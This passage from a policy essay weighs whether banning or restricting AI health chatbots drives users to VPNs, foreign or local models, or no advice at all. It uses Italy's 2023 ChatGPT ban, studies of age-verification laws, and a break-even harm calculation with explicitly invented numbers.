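Campaigners tend to cite larger increases. The digital rights group EFF cites a 1,150% increase in VPN demand in Florida after the state's law took effect, and argues that such laws drive people to less safe sites. An economist at the Phoenix Center, a policy institute, found that searches for VPNs rose 47% in the week that age checks began and stayed high for about 20 weeks. But a large percentage rise from a low base may involve few people, and people who use a VPN to reach Pornhub are still visiting the same site rather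 than a more dangerous one.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned at the end of the month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italians' behaviour with that of people in other EU countries.

On the first working day of the ban, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52.2 points higher than expected. (These points are on Google's relative scale and aren't a percentage of all searches.) The effect faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week. Italians also used Tor more, a network that hides its users' locations. The number connecting through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by roughly a tenth over the week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

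Kreitmeir and Raschky think the searches faded because people had found a way to reach ChatGPT. Some may have given up instead, and search data can't distinguish between the two. The figures also cover all internet users in Italy, as *Beyond Code* (2025) points out in its own analysis of the ban, so they don't show how many ChatGPT users got around it.

The effect of Italy's chatbot ban on people's work is less clear than it first seemed. In an early version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% for two days. When they expanded the sample from about 8,000 programmers to more than 36,000 and changed how they measured output, they found no clear overall effect. Less experienced programmers did slightly more work, and other people accepted more of their code. Someone who loses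 access to a chatbot isn't always worse off, particularly if they had trouble spotting its mistakes.

Neither the Italian study nor the studies of adult websites measured whether people switched to software on their own devices. Switching would have been hard in 2023. According to Android Authority, mostly developers and early adopters ran capable models on phones until about this year.

### Evidence from health care

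The evidence from health care itself is more limited. The ban on pharmacy advertisements and the surveys of Promethease users both suggest that some people got around a restriction, but neither shows what share of users did.

The seven states that Ruder lists as banning AI therapy should provide a better test. A researcher could compare chatbot use in Illinois with use in neighbouring states, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

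Strict rules might not push many people to local models, because someone in Illinois who loses access to a therapy app can open ChatGPT instead. That is also displacement, from a specialised product to a general one, and it takes no technical skill.

### Where would people go first?

If ChatGPT stopped answering the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, the easiest alternative would be to type the same words into a search engine. Using another chatbot would take hardly more effort. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that 84% of Americans who use AI for health information use ChatGPT and 49% use Gemini. Those figures total well over 100%, so many of these people already use both.

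If the rule covered every major American chatbot, people could use a foreign one whose owner ignored the rule, or reach ChatGPT through a VPN, as many Italians apparently did. Both are easier than running a local model, which requires knowing that local models exist, picking an app and a model, and downloading a large file to a phone with enough memory. Older and cheaper phones are unsuitable, according to PocketPal's description in Google's store, reproduced in Similarweb's *PocketPal AI app analytics for April 24*.

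Habit would probably keep many people from switching to unregulated tools. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of American adults ever use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini, while only 6% use Claude, although it is free to try and among the best chatbots available. Similarly, when OpenAI gave some of its users a separate space for health questions, more than 70% of their health conversations still took place outside it, often because a question came up while they were doing something else. People who don't move to another part of the same app are unlikely to install a new one just to ask about back pain.

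Some people have much stronger reasons than others to switch to a local model. A soldier who wants to hide a psychiatric problem or someone who often has no signal may already prefer one. Someone whose doctor has refused them a drug might look for a model that gives instructions for taking it. The people who switch could therefore be at higher risk than the average ChatGPT user, so even a small amount of displacement could do disproportionate harm.

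Running a model locally is also getting easier, and a ban would give developers a good reason to make local medical apps even simpler, because millions of people would be looking for one. If only 1% of OpenAI's weekly health users switched, local apps would gain 3 million users, about seven times the estimated monthly users of AI Edge Gallery and PocketPal combined. A study that ended two months after a ban, as Brown and colleagues' did, could miss most of this growth.

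### A break-even sum

A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how many people a ban could push toward unregulated tools before it did more harm than good. Harm here means serious injuries per 10,000 people per year, including those that happen because someone didn't get advice they needed.

- r is the harm among people who use the restricted tool, such as a cloud chatbot
- u is the harm among people who use an unregulated tool instead
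- n is the harm among people who use neither
- s is the share of users who switch to the unregulated tool after a ban

Everyone else goes without, so the average harm after the ban is s·u + (1 − s)·n. The ban reduces harm only if this average is less than r.

If r = 4, u = 8 and n = 2, the unregulated tool is twice as dangerous as the restricted one, and going without is safest. When a share s of users switch to the unregulated tool, the average harm after the ban is 8s + 2(1 − s), or 2 + 6s, so the ban reduces harm only if fewer than a third of users switch. Harm falls from 4 to 2.6 if a tenth of them switch, but rises to 5 if half do.

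Suppose going without advice is worse than using the chatbot, perhaps because people ignore symptoms they should have acted on. If n is 5 and u is still 8, the harm to each user rises from 4 to either 5 or 8. The ban then does harm even if no one switches to a local model.

The unregulated tool could also be safer than the restricted one, especially if it is just a good medical website. That gives four cases:

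| Situation | r | u | n | When the ban reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users switch to something worse, and going without is safer | 4 | 8 | 2 | If fewer than a third switch |
| Users switch to something better, and going without is safer | 4 | 3 | 2 | Always |
| Users switch to something worse, and going without is worse | 4 | 8 | 5 | Never |
| Users switch to something better, but going without is worse | 4 | 3 | 6 | If more than two-thirds switch |

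In the last case displacement is a good thing, and a government that wanted to reduce harm would help people find the other tool.

The sum so far assumes that nobody gets around the ban. People who still reach ChatGPT through a VPN face the same risk as before, so they make the ban's effect smaller but can't reverse it. On adult websites, about 60% of the time on complying sites continued, 20% moved elsewhere and 20% stopped. With the harms from the first case, the same split would give:

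0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4

The ban would make things slightly worse. But if u were 5 instead of 8, the result would be 3.8 and the ban would help a little. Neither result is a forecast, because the time people spend viewing pornography is a poor guide to what they do about a symptom. Nobody knows how dangerous the alternative is, and these results show that whether the ban helps can depend on it.

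A government could also require testing and corrections instead of shutting a service down. If these lower the chatbot's harm from 4 to 3, but some users dislike the new version and leave for a tool with a harm of 8, the rule still reduces total harm as long as fewer than a fifth of all users leave. Users would also have less reason to leave than after a shutdown, because the chatbot would still answer their questions.

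### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

Nobody has measured r, u or n by counting actual injuries. Researchers have measured how often models give wrong or harmful answers in written cases, and Ren's results suggest that models small enough for a phone give harmful answers more often than larger ones. That is a reason to think u is higher than r for people who switch to a local model, but the size of the difference is unknown because some users ignore bad advice.

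If most people would go to a search engine instead, u should be the harm from searching the web. In the Oxford trial, people who used their normal sources did at least as well as those who used a chatbot. r may be lower with newer chatbots, but the trial gives no reason to assume that everyone who leaves a chatbot will end up with something worse.

The value of n is the least certain, and it must vary widely. Someone with a sore back who can ask a pharmacist about ibuprofen loses very little when a chatbot refuses to answer, but someone with chest pain who can't afford a doctor, and who would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had told them to, could lose a great deal. Axios reports that some people use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves or manage their care because they have trouble seeing a doctor. An average would hide this difference, so a ban might prevent injuries overall while causing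 them among people with the worst access to care.

Researchers have measured a quantity similar to s for adult websites, but not for medical advice. The Oxford trial didn't measure s or n, because it assigned people to use either a chatbot or their usual sources, and nobody had to go without.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues against strict rules on AI health advice. It warns that if companies were liable for every harmful thing a user does after seeking advice, they would stop offering it. It would rather educate users, have them formally accept the risks, and deal with real injuries through existing law. *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways*, also from R Street, argues that online restrictions are often ineffective and may lead to more dangerous behaviour.

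The warning about liability is reasonable because a company can lose a lawsuit over one bad answer but earns little from one good answer. Refusing difficult questions may therefore be its safest choice, even when most of its answers would have helped. The claim about dangerous behaviour has less support. Brown and colleagues found that most people kept using the site they knew or went to a famous rival, and some stopped altogether.

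People who favour stricter rules can accept that some users will switch to unregulated tools. Liu and Liu argue that oversight should be stronger when a system reaches more people, when its mistakes could be severe or hard to reverse, and when users can easily act on its advice. They also point out that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy, which makes it harder for them to check what a chatbot tells them. Bad advice about blood thinners could affect far more people if it came from ChatGPT than if it came from MedPsy. On this view, making ChatGPT safer is worthwhile even if the regulator can't control MedPsy.

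The invented numbers support this argument when the rule improves a service. If the chatbot's harm falls from 4 to 3 and one user in a hundred leaves for a tool with a harm of 8, the average harm still falls to 3.05. The argument is much weaker for a ban, because nobody is left using a safer chatbot. Some people use other tools and some get no advice, and whether they are better off depends mostly on n.

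Much of the disagreement is about what people do when a chatbot refuses to answer. R Street treats a refused question as information lost, while supporters of a ban tend to assume that the person will see a doctor or read something more reliable. Either could be right for a particular patient. Brown and colleagues could measure what people did because the states introduced their laws at different times. If states also restrict medical chatbots at different times, researchers could compare emergency visits and calls to poison centres before and after each law to find out what happens to the people who stop asking.
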